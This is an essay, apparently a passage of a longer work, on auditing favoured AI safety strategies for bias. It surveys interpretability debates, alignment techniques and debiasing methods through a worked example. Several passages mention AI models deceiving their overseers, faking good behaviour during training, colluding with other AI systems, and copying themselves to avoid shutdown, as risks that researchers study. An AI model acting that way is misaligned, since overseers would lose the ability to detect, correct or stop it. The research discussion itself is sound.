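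Katzke and Futerman want countries to verify each other's restraint, and they discuss the resulting trade-off between transparency and security. Scher and colleagues concede more directly that not racing has a downside, saying their treaty would give up the American lead.

Other critics argue that racing is riskier and less rewarding than its supporters claim. They doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers, and think that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the expected benefits with much less risk. By saying "most", they allow that countries might lose some benefits by not racing, though they still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest.

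Katzke and Futerman start from different assumptions than these critics, so their objections can't simply be added together. If winning the race isn't decisive, a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent it. An opponent of racing can still argue that it is too dangerous if superintelligence is decisive and not worth the risk if it isn't. Like Belrose's case against a pause, this argument overlooks an intermediate possibility, that superintelligence brings an advantage worth having but too gradually to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and such a lead might secure some of that advantage.

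Racers' motives are also open to question. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI researchers now say that China will build superintelligence if they don't, but this wasn't the reason people gave when OpenAI began. Lewis counts a reason that appears late as a sign of bias. However, Chinese AI was much less advanced in 2015, so an honest person could have become worried about it since then.

### When a long list of benefits is a strength

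Interpretability researchers study how AI models produce their answers internally. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments that this research might reduce the danger from AI. For example, researchers could check whether a model was deceiving them, regulators could require such checks, and developers who could inspect each other's models might find it easier to cooperate.

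Nanda claims only that interpretability could help in many ways, not that it is the best method for each. The items on his list could still be afterthoughts, since he wrote it in one to three hours and says that some of them overlap substantially. But he also ran a small discussion group that rated the items, putting speeding up other alignment research first, detecting deception second and cooperation between developers last. This suggests that he wasn't just piling up reasons, because he wouldn't have needed to say which ones were weak.

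The value of a long list depends on whether its items can fail separately. Suppose each of the 19 has a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁹ = 86%

If all the items on the list depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is 10%, however long the list is. Many of Nanda's items would be much easier if researchers could recognise a dangerous model by examining its internals. These include checking finished models, monitoring training, supporting regulation and building trust between developers.

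In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) objects that researchers try to serve too many objectives at once with interpretability, and that other methods usually serve each of them better. He thinks researchers are more likely to discover deception by prompting a model than by examining its internals, and that people who want more coordination should work on it directly.

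He also argued that interpretability could be harmful, so his own essay comes close to arguing that it does badly on every criterion. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* states that it errs towards claims that are too strong. In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël rated how likely each claim was to be right, with ratings ranging from more than 90% to less than 10%. He no longer thought that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish, and he had become more optimistic about the field, though he still thought other work should come first.

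His confidence fell when some of his reasons failed, which is a good sign. He was less critical of the alternatives he had recommended. He said he was very happy with all of them, though he admitted that a warning attached to one was probably wrong. By then he had co-founded an organisation to pursue that approach.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to the original essay that people can't judge new science by listing its uses, because nobody could have predicted the uses of electricity before understanding it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point about Newton and Darwin. If this is the real reason to support interpretability, the 19 theories are only illustrations, and refuting them one at a time shouldn't change Ngo's mind.

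That isn't a sign of bias if supporters say so from the start, and Nanda's list did include the question of whether understanding AI needed any further justification. But the argument would support almost any basic research on AI. To show that interpretability deserves more money than other basic research, Ngo has to rely on his further claim that it is the best way to understand how deep learning works. He did concede that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

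Supporters have since made other concessions. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* accepts that Charbel-Raphaël had three valid general reasons for doubt, then tries to answer them. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda presents interpretability as one safeguard among several, rather than the "one true path" to detecting deception. That view weakens an argument his discussion group had rated second.

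Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability be judged by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. This test could help separate real benefits from benefits added as afterthoughts. If a developer postponed a release because of something researchers found inside the model, that would be evidence for the value of auditing, while an elegant explanation that changed nobody's plans would not be.

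### Techniques that fail together

Researchers can also compare technical approaches in ways that make their drawbacks hard to hide. In 2020 Evan Hubinger assessed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI on four criteria. The two safety criteria were whether the training objective was a good one and whether the trained system would pursue it. The other two were whether developers could afford the training and whether the finished system would perform well enough to compete. Hubinger assessed each criterion separately, so a proposal's supporters couldn't use its safety to cover up its cost.

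*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which of seven conditions might make each of seven alignment techniques fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost. The other six include sudden jumps in AI's abilities, models that learn early to fake good behaviour, and AI systems that collude with each other.

| Technique | Does cost threaten it? | Other conditions that threaten it, out of 6 |
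|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | No | 5 |
| Training on AI feedback | No | 6 |
| Weaker supervisors training stronger AI | No | 6 |
| AI systems debating before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Altering a model's internal representations | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI, which explains but doesn't act | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification, in which a human splits tasks among AI systems | Yes | 1 |

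The techniques with the fewest other weaknesses are the ones that developers are least likely to pay for. These totals come from exploratory judgements, not experiments, and some are uncertain. For example, Dung and Mai's discussion suggests that deception and collusion could also threaten iterated amplification, which would raise its total from 1 to 3.

No technique is best on every condition, but altering internal representations does at least as well as human feedback on all seven and better on three. Dung and Mai don't conclude that developers should abandon human feedback, and that conclusion would be a mistake on this evidence, because the totals don't measure how much each technique achieves when it works.

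Developers can also combine techniques, and the most useful one to add may be less reliable on its own than the alternatives. Suppose a developer already uses a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails in exactly the same situations doesn't help, but adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces the chance that both fail to 2%.

For this reason, Dung and Mai are interested in combining debate with altering internal representations. Debate might expose the early deception that threatens representation-altering, and representation-altering resists four of the five conditions that threaten debate. Neither protects against a model that generalises from its training in dangerous ways, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. But supporters of the combination don't need to claim that either technique is best on every criterion.

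### Disagreement among specialists

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. They disagreed about the danger as well as what to do about it:

| View | Supported it | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI might take over | 7 | 2 |
| Governments should regulate AI development | 7 | 2 |
| AI development should slow down | 3 | 1 |
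| Interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |

The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone, so people missing from a row may not have been asked about that topic. The sample wasn't representative either. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. Including MIRI would probably have widened the disagreement.

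Some of these differences come from a single forecast. Belrose, who was among the 17, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and was more worried about extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. This helps explain why she both favoured open models and opposed a pause. If she is wrong about takeover, she may be wrong about both strategies.

Several of the specialists mentioned drawbacks of strategies they supported, or advantages of ones they opposed. Belrose accepted that open models increase the risk of misuse. Ajeya Cotra thought that research that helps people understand and control AI is worth doing, even though much of it will also speed up AI development. Alex Turner would have preferred slower progress, but opposed calls for a pause because he thought the technical fears behind them were baseless. The interviewer had asked people whether the work they favoured could backfire,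 so some of these admissions may not show unusual candour.

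## How a researcher can audit a favoured strategy

Several of the specialists may have admitted drawbacks only because an interviewer asked whether their work could backfire. A researcher working alone can ask herself questions of that kind. Marta needs an afternoon and a separate sheet of paper for each criterion:

1. Write down the criteria and the rival strategies, and fix both lists before scoring anything.
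2. Score every strategy on one criterion before moving on to the next.
3. Name the criterion on which the favourite does worst, and the people who would bear the cost.
4. Next to each score, write down a finding that would change it.
5. Work out how heavily each criterion would have to count for a rival to win.

Fixing the lists early stops Marta from adding a criterion because openness does well on it. Her criteria should include whatever each rival's supporters care about most, and her options should include the closest variants of her plan, such as open release after six months. People tend to leave these out. *Outsmart your own biases*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, counts tunnel vision about objectives and about options among the most stubborn biases, and warns that being aware of them isn't enough.

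Most people assess one strategy on every criterion before moving on to the next, which makes it easy for support for a strategy to spread from one judgement to another. If Marta scores all the strategies on misuse first, she has to ask which would best keep AI away from criminals, and openness gets no credit for helping the economy. She should cover each score sheet before starting the next and leave the totals until the end. She can still cheat, so several independent assessors would be better protection than one careful person.

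The evidence for this procedure is indirect. It comes from experiments on how judgements bias each other, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on people choosing between AI strategies.

### A worked example

Marta compares strategy A, publishing a model's weights as soon as testing ends, with strategy B, giving access only to vetted researchers. She scores both out of ten, where higher is better, first in her usual way and then one criterion at a time.

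| Criterion | A, first scores | B, first scores | A, scored separately | B, scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI's benefits | 9 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Avoiding misalignment | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Avoiding misuse | 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Spreading power widely | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 22 | 30 | 29 |

These numbers are invented. They illustrate the method and measure nothing, and a real audit might leave the first scores as they were.

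A dominates B on the first scores. After separate scoring, A is still best overall if all five criteria count equally, but it loses on misalignment and misuse. Misuse is its worst criterion, and the people harmed would be victims of fraud and computer attacks. Few of them use Marta's models, so she probably hears much less from them than from the developers who benefit.

To find the weights at which B wins, let misuse count w times as much as each of the other criteria. A is 5 points ahead on the other four together and 4 points behind on misuse, so

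A's lead = 5 − 4w

B wins once w is above 1.25. If misuse counts double, B wins by 37 to 34. B also wins if misalignment counts more than 1.5 times as much as each of the others, or if keeping AI's benefits counts less than two-thirds as much. Changing only the weight on feasibility would never put B ahead.

On Marta's first scores, no set of weights put B ahead. Now she has to explain why misuse shouldn't count a quarter more than everything else, which is what she and her critics disagree about.

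The findings in step 4 are a check on the scores themselves. Marta gave A a 4 on misuse because she thinks criminals would gain new abilities from the model. If tests showed that models already in circulation help them just as much, she might raise the score to 7, and A would lead 33 to 29. If tests showed that the model was much better at writing malware than anything criminals can already get, she might lower it to 2, and B would win 29 to 28. She should write down both possible results before she looks for the tests. If she can't think of any result that would lower one of A's scores, that score probably doesn't depend on evidence.

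It will take years to learn some things, such as how open release affects the distribution of power. An honest score for A on that criterion might be anything from 4 to 9. A's total would then be between 27 and 32, and Marta couldn't say which strategy was ahead.

### Considering the opposite

While scoring, Marta will keep meeting studies that support or threaten openness, and she needs a way to read them evenly. Deciding to be fair doesn't seem to be enough. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each of the three groups had 20 supporters and 20 opponents. People given no special instructions held more extreme views after reading the mixed evidence than before, and so did people told to be as objective and unbiased as they could.

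The third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Their views polarised significantly less. Lord and colleagues found the same advantage in a second experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

When Marta dismisses a study linking open models to fraud because it covers only one country, she can take a minute to ask whether she would have raised the same objection if the study had found no link.

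Later results have been less encouraging. In a doctoral dissertation, Daniel Laughlin found that the instruction had a significant effect on views about technology in education, but not on views about capital punishment, the original topic. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested the instruction in a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers know the results. Considering the opposite didn't significantly reduce people's tendency to rate welcome evidence more highly, and there was little sign that it made them more willing to look at unwelcome evidence. Teaching people about bias did no better. An appeal to social norms made people less selective about what they read, but it didn't make them judge it more fairly.

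So Marta should probably ask the question, since it costs almost nothing, but a score that survives it could still be biased.

In an experiment by Barbara O'Brien, students read half of a police file about a shooting. Those who then named the most likely culprit and gave their reasons became more biased against him than students who read on without naming anyone. Students who also explained why they might be wrong were no more biased than those who had named nobody. So if Marta writes a memo on why openness is best before her audit, it could bias her towards openness unless she adds a page on why it might not be best.

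*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) notes that O'Brien's students became less biased when they tried to refute their theory, but not when they only generated alternatives to it. Long lists can also be a problem. When Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people for as many as ten ways an event could have turned out differently, the exercise backfired, apparently because people found it hard and took the difficulty as a sign that there were few. A researcher is therefore probably better off looking for two or three serious reasons why openness might fail than trying to compile a long list.

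Lenz and colleagues also tested the idea with 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. They then received evidence that the man couldn't have reached the park before 17:27, which left him at most seven minutes to commit the crime. Some officers had to list how the evidence supported their earlier answer, and others had to list how it contradicted that answer.

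The two groups rated the man's guilt about equally, but the officers who had looked for contradictions were more likely to propose next steps that could prove them wrong. There may have been little bias to remove. In a small pilot, people rated the suspect's guilt at 51 out of 100 and an unknown person's at 41, which wasn't a clear difference. Most of the officers were also still in training.

If the result carries over, an audit might change what Marta does next even if it doesn't change her scores. She might search for cases in which criminals used an open model because no closed one would help them, instead of surveying satisfied developers again as she had planned. In the long run, that could matter more than lowering a score from 6 to 5.

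### Trying the change in reverse

Some strategies look best mainly because they are what an organisation already does. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a check for this in *The Reversal Test*. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall, the researcher asks her whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present value can't be improved on. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things are.

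Their own example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising it would have bad consequences, but hardly any of them would want to lower it. They would therefore have to believe that people are already about as intelligent as they should be. That would be quite a coincidence, because a quantity can take many values, and only a few are better than the values on either side.

Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers to show how strong the bias can be. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both chose among the same kinds of combinations of reliability and price:

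| | Preferred their own current service | Preferred the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with high reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Customers with low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Suppose Marta's organisation tests each model for eight weeks before publishing it. She opposes sixteen weeks because the public would wait longer for the benefits. If she also opposes cutting testing to four weeks, which would bring the benefits sooner, she needs to explain why eight is right.

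Marta may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that a value can be the best one if some process has already pushed it there, as evolution may have done with the size of the human heart. She would have a similar explanation if the organisation had tried four weeks and sixteen, and had found that nearly all serious faults turned up by the eighth. Switching can also cause more trouble than the improvement is worth, which is a reason for the United States to keep its old units even if metric ones are better. The possible losses from a change may also be much larger than the possible gains.

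The drawbacks of making a change are easy to exaggerate, so Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and that a safe treatment would cancel the effect exactly. People would surely take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If so, greater intelligence must be good, and it would have been good without the poison too.

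In Marta's case, the equivalent of the poison might be a new kind of fault that is so hard to find that eight weeks of testing catch only as much as four used to. She extends testing to sixteen weeks to keep up. Then better tools arrive, and sixteen weeks catch far more than eight ever did. If she would keep the sixteen weeks for the extra safety, she seems to think more thorough testing is worth the wait, so her objection to it today may be mostly an objection to change.

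Bostrom and Ord say the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since it is less surprising for the best value to lie somewhere in a wide range than in a narrow one. So someone who opposes both a total halt and an all-out race needn't be attached to the present pace of AI development. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that people can meet the test's challenge in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord also defend the test by argument, but the electricity survey is only evidence that the bias exists and doesn't show that the test removes it.

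The test was also designed for people who defend the status quo, and a campaigner for a pause wants to change it. But she can use the test on the details of her plan. If she wants to ban training runs above a certain size, and thinks both a higher and a lower limit would be worse, she should be able to explain why.

### Stating the other side's case

Before Marta scores strategy B, she should check whether she understands it. She can use the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2011. It tests whether someone can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them (EA Forum, *Ideological Turing test*).

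Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how well a person can argue for a view she opposes. She passes if her opponents agree with her arguments for their side at least as often as they agree with arguments by people who hold the view. Suppose Marta writes a case for restricting access to vetted researchers and mixes it with cases by supporters of that policy. If an average of 14 out of 20 supporters agree with the genuine cases, at least 14 have to agree with hers for her to pass.

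People are better than one might expect at arguing for a view they oppose. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, between 54% and 71% passed when they argued the other side on Brexit, Covid vaccination or veganism. Those who passed were also less inclined to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that Americans from each party could convincingly imitate the other in 100-word statements. Students for and against the Vietnam War did less well in a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, which Econlib describes. They wrote statements for both sides, and each side rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of those its own members had written.

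Passing with a short statement shows little, because a few familiar phrases are enough to sound like a member of the other party. Marta would learn more from writing two pages on a single criterion, such as misuse, including the answers that supporters of restricted access would give to her best objections.

Even then, passing wouldn't show that she weighs her opponents' arguments fairly, since she may know them well from years of rebutting them. Failing would be more informative, because it would mean she had been scoring B on a case its supporters don't recognise. Her score for B would be worth little until she found out what they think.

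It's also unclear whether the exercise improves anyone's judgement. Brand and colleagues used it to measure open-mindedness, not to increase it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used it as a treatment to reduce hostility between opposing sides. They assigned 203 people to argue for their own side or the opposite one. But a person could become less hostile to supporters of a pause and still misjudge the evidence about pauses.

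### Training

A course on bias might be a simpler option. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested one on people whose work resembles an AI strategist's. The analysts had helped a European government assess threats such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and the 56 who completed the study were more than half of all such analysts in the country. The study also included a comparison group of 116 master's students.

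In about 40 minutes of training, participants heard a short lecture and then worked through a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before and after, they answered questions that measured whether they would test a hypothesis by looking only for evidence that would confirm it. Bias fell by about the same amount in both groups. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risk, so professional experience may help with this kind of task more than it seems to help with politics.

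After the training, though, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average. Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested them straight away and had no untrained group take the second test, so practice could account for some of the gain. Both groups still thought they were less biased than the average person, and their ratings of their own bias were unrelated to their actual bias.

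*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives more persuasive evidence that the effects last. Its 290 participants were graduate students who took the training either before or after an unannounced case, also based on *Challenger*. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports a 29% reduction and an average gap of 18 days between the training and the case.

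However, none of those students had a career that depended on the answer, and other studies are less favourable. *The debiasing paradox* cites a systematic review that found limited transfer from training to other settings, and *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* calls the evidence mixed on whether people use such training in the field. Marta might as well take the course if somebody offers it, but the five steps, unlike a course, leave a written record that her colleague can check.

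### Correcting too far

People who know that something has influenced them sometimes overcorrect. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) got people thinking about a character trait in what looked like a separate task, then asked them for a judgement where that trait was relevant. People who weren't reminded of the earlier task judged in line with the trait, while those who were reminded shifted their judgements away from it.

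An advocate who has just read about motivated reasoning could do the same to her favourite strategy. Suppose Marta finishes her separate scoring, still distrusts herself, and takes another point off each of A's five scores. A's total drops from 30 to 25 and B wins by four points, although she has learned nothing new about either strategy. If the separate scores were already fair, her extra deduction biases the comparison against openness.

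A researcher shouldn't lower a strategy's scores merely because she favours it. She should change a score only for a reason specific to that score, such as a study she misread or a rival she compared unfairly. If her strategy still comes first on every criterion after an honest audit, she should say so and show her working, even though the result will look suspicious. Dropping the best strategy to seem impartial could do as much harm as promoting a bad one.

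Inventing a small drawback is a more tempting way to look balanced. Starting from her first scores, Marta could lower A from 8 to 7 on misuse and announce that openness isn't perfect. A would then win by 41 to 22. It would still be ahead on every criterion, so no choice of weights would make B win.

After separate scoring, by contrast, she gave A a 4 on misuse and B an 8. Anyone who cares about misuse a little more than Marta does can use those scores to argue for B. An admission affects a decision if it could lead someone with reasonable priorities to choose differently, even if the person making it doesn't. For example, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that the United States would lose its lead under a halt. Its supporters still want the halt, but the admission shows a reader who values that lead exactly where to disagree with them.

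Whether an admission is a real concession can depend on the audience. The more careful vegan in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* admits that the diet does worse on taste. This barely weakens her case to someone who cares only about animals, but it may lose her the argument with a restaurant owner.

Vagueness is usually a bad sign. "Every approach has risks" is as true of B as of A, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Marta's colleague can look into a specific claim such as "Open release would probably make fraud easier, and pensioners would lose most from it", and her opponents could quote it against her.

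It also helps to ask what Marta did after admitting that misuse is the weak point of openness. Someone who really believes this will want to act on it, perhaps by holding back the models that are best at breaking into computers or setting aside money to help victims. If her release plan and budget haven't changed, she probably doesn't think the problem matters much. She might be right, but then she should raise openness's score on misuse and defend the higher number.

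All the suspicious arguments Lewis lists come from supporters of causes such as animal welfare, global poverty and life extension. He admits that he couldn't think of good examples among people who work on the far future, and says this is probably because either he is biased or less esoteric causes attract more people who make such mistakes. A reader who knows this can look for the missing examples.

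## How an organisation can audit its strategy

If Marta's audit goes well, her manager might ask all 25 people in the organisation to score open release the same way, and then average the results. Their random errors would mostly cancel out, but any bias they share would remain. Suppose each person's score for openness typically has a random error of 2 points, and everyone also scores it 1 point too high because the organisation hires people who already like openness. Averaging 25 scores cuts the random error to 2/√25, or 0.4 points, but the 1-point bias remains, so the organisation would become more confident in a wrong score.

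An internal audit could favour the organisation's existing strategy even if everyone were careful. People who think open models are dangerous seldom apply to a company that publishes them, and staff who come to think so may leave. Those who stay have salaries that depend on the strategy, and a report against it could lead to their friends losing their jobs. Discussion may not help, since in Russo's experiments groups distorted information more than individuals did once every member favoured the same option. So the organisation needs to involve people who don't share its preference, or at least arrange the work so that the preference has less effect.

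### Declaring an interest

The easiest safeguard is to tell readers what the author stands to gain. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay on whether to pause AI. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He then wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI systems and stop making more hardware for them, possibly for decades. He was less sure about partial pauses and more enthusiastic about responsible scaling policies, in which companies say in advance what would make them pause. He had spent months helping to get companies to adopt these policies.

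A reader who knows about Karnofsky's marriage can see that the policy he was working on was much less burdensome for Anthropic than a pause, and that a worldwide pause would have cost his family a lot of money. Endorsing a pause that depends on everybody agreeing, however, puts little of that money at risk. The disclosure helps readers choose which claims to examine, but they can't tell from it how far his interests affected those claims, if at all. His admission that governments might treat scaling policies as sufficient and not take stronger measures is more useful to readers.

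People are not very good at correcting for a disclosed interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

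Expert readers may not adjust at all when a conflict of interest is disclosed. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw the authors' declarations of interest and others didn't. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the declarations made no difference to the reviewers' ratings.

Disclosure seems to work better when people can still avoid a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had the choice were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it. An organisation could therefore ask for declarations before it decides who will assess its strategy, and give the work to people with less to declare.

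### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

An organisation can also divide the work so that no one forms an overall view too early. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed a procedure for this with Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They called it the Mediating Assessments Protocol. If Marta's board used it to review open release, it would go like this:

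1. The board agrees on a handful of criteria before anyone gathers evidence.
2. A different person or team assesses each criterion, without seeing the other assessments. Each one ends with a rating of how strongly the evidence on that criterion supports or opposes open release, ignoring how important the criterion is.
3. The board discusses one criterion at a time. Members decide individually whether they accept the rating, and then discuss it as a group. Nobody comments on open release as a whole.
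4. The board displays all the ratings together. Only then do members discuss the overall decision and vote.

The board should assess any make-or-break criterion first, and it can stop early if it finds something that would rule the strategy out. Kahneman said an essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition", according to the NZ Herald.

The experimental evidence comes mostly from job interviews. An interviewer who forms an early impression tends to ask questions that confirm it, and dozens of studies have found that hiring decisions are more accurate when interviewers rate specific traits separately. In the 1950s Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits on six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted a recruit's later performance better than an interviewer's general impression had. An intuitive judgement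 made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

The army could check its predictions against how recruits later performed, which nobody can yet do for AI strategies. The interviewers also had no reason to want a particular recruit to succeed. For strategic decisions, Lovallo and his co-authors cite a venture capital firm whose members told them the protocol saved time and had improved several investments. Those members had chosen the method themselves, and the authors say its quantitative effects will take years to assess.

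Using separate assessors can stop a verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but it can't remove a preference they all share. In the earlier example of two equally good strategies, a 65% chance of each verdict favouring A raised A's chance of winning all four remaining criteria from 6% to 18%. If that bias comes from knowing that A won the first criterion, four assessors who don't know this should bring the chance back to 6%. If it comes from the organisation's choice of staff, all four will share it and the chance will still be 18%. Marta's board should therefore give some criteria to outsiders, starting with misuse, where openness was weakest in her own separate scoring.

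The protocol also leaves room for bias at the final vote. Lovallo and his co-authors advise against giving the criteria explicit weights, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and their informed intuition has some value. But a board that saw openness lose on misuse and misalignment could then feel that those criteria matter less. To make that harder, each member could write down, before seeing any ratings, how much each criterion should count, and explain any later change.

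### Assigned and genuine dissenters

A board whose members all like openness might appoint someone to argue against it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocates improved decisions compared with relying on an expert's recommendation. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions to a problem, and better ones, than someone playing the role did. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

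Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Groups that agreed tended to look for information supporting their choice. Appointing a devil's advocate did less to prevent this than including someone who really disagreed.

An organisation that hires people for their belief in its strategy may have no sincere dissenters left. It could pay a supporter of a rival strategy, such as restricted access, to attend board meetings, or ask former employees why they left. A real opponent will notice if the board ignores an objection and may raise it again in public, whereas a devil's advocate can stop when the meeting ends.

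### Imagining failure and comparing explanations

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Marta's colleagues might imagine that it is 2030 and open release has turned out to be a serious mistake. The exercise lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal, since everyone has to think of a reason for the failure.

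Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. Writers on management often cite this study's figure as evidence that premortems make people 30% better at identifying why plans will fail, but the study didn't test whether the reasons were right. In a later experiment with 178 people, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than other kinds of criticism did. That is an improvement if people were overconfident, but a premortem might also lower confidence in a good plan, so a board that runs one on open release should run one on restricted access as well.

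Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate exercise called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

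Suppose Marta wants to know whether open release reduces computer crime, increases it or makes no difference. She has been citing the thousands of developers who use her organisation's models, but that fact is consistent with all three answers, so it can't help her choose. A rise in attacks that investigators traced to open models would count against the claim that open release reduces crime and, to a lesser extent, the claim that it makes no difference.

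Analysis of competing hypotheses has done badly in trials, although it looks like a good defence against one-sided reading. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts, training one group in the method and leaving the other to work as they liked. The untrained group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that the method had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

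One likely reason is that the analyst still has to fill in the table. Someone who favours openness can mark the rise in attacks as consistent with every answer, by suggesting that police have simply got better at tracing them. The table lets a colleague see that judgement, which is useful, but the judgement can still be biased.

Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging would improve the estimates of Marta's colleagues less because, unlike those analysts, they have a stake in the answer. The same applies to averaging their scores.

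### Working with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together or examine each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Over eight weeks they read, wrote and argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent about 31.

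| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer. The best one was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning that answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

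The sceptics and the concerned group were closer on the longer term. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at about 30%, and the concerned group at about 40%, so they disagreed mostly about how soon it might happen. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to think that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

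If the two groups had picked their facts to suit their conclusions, they might have changed their views more once their opponents supplied the missing facts. The small change suggests a deeper disagreement, but motivated reasoning could also explain it, since both groups had publicly known views to defend. The institute had also chosen people from opposite ends of the debate, and people nearer the middle might have changed their views more.

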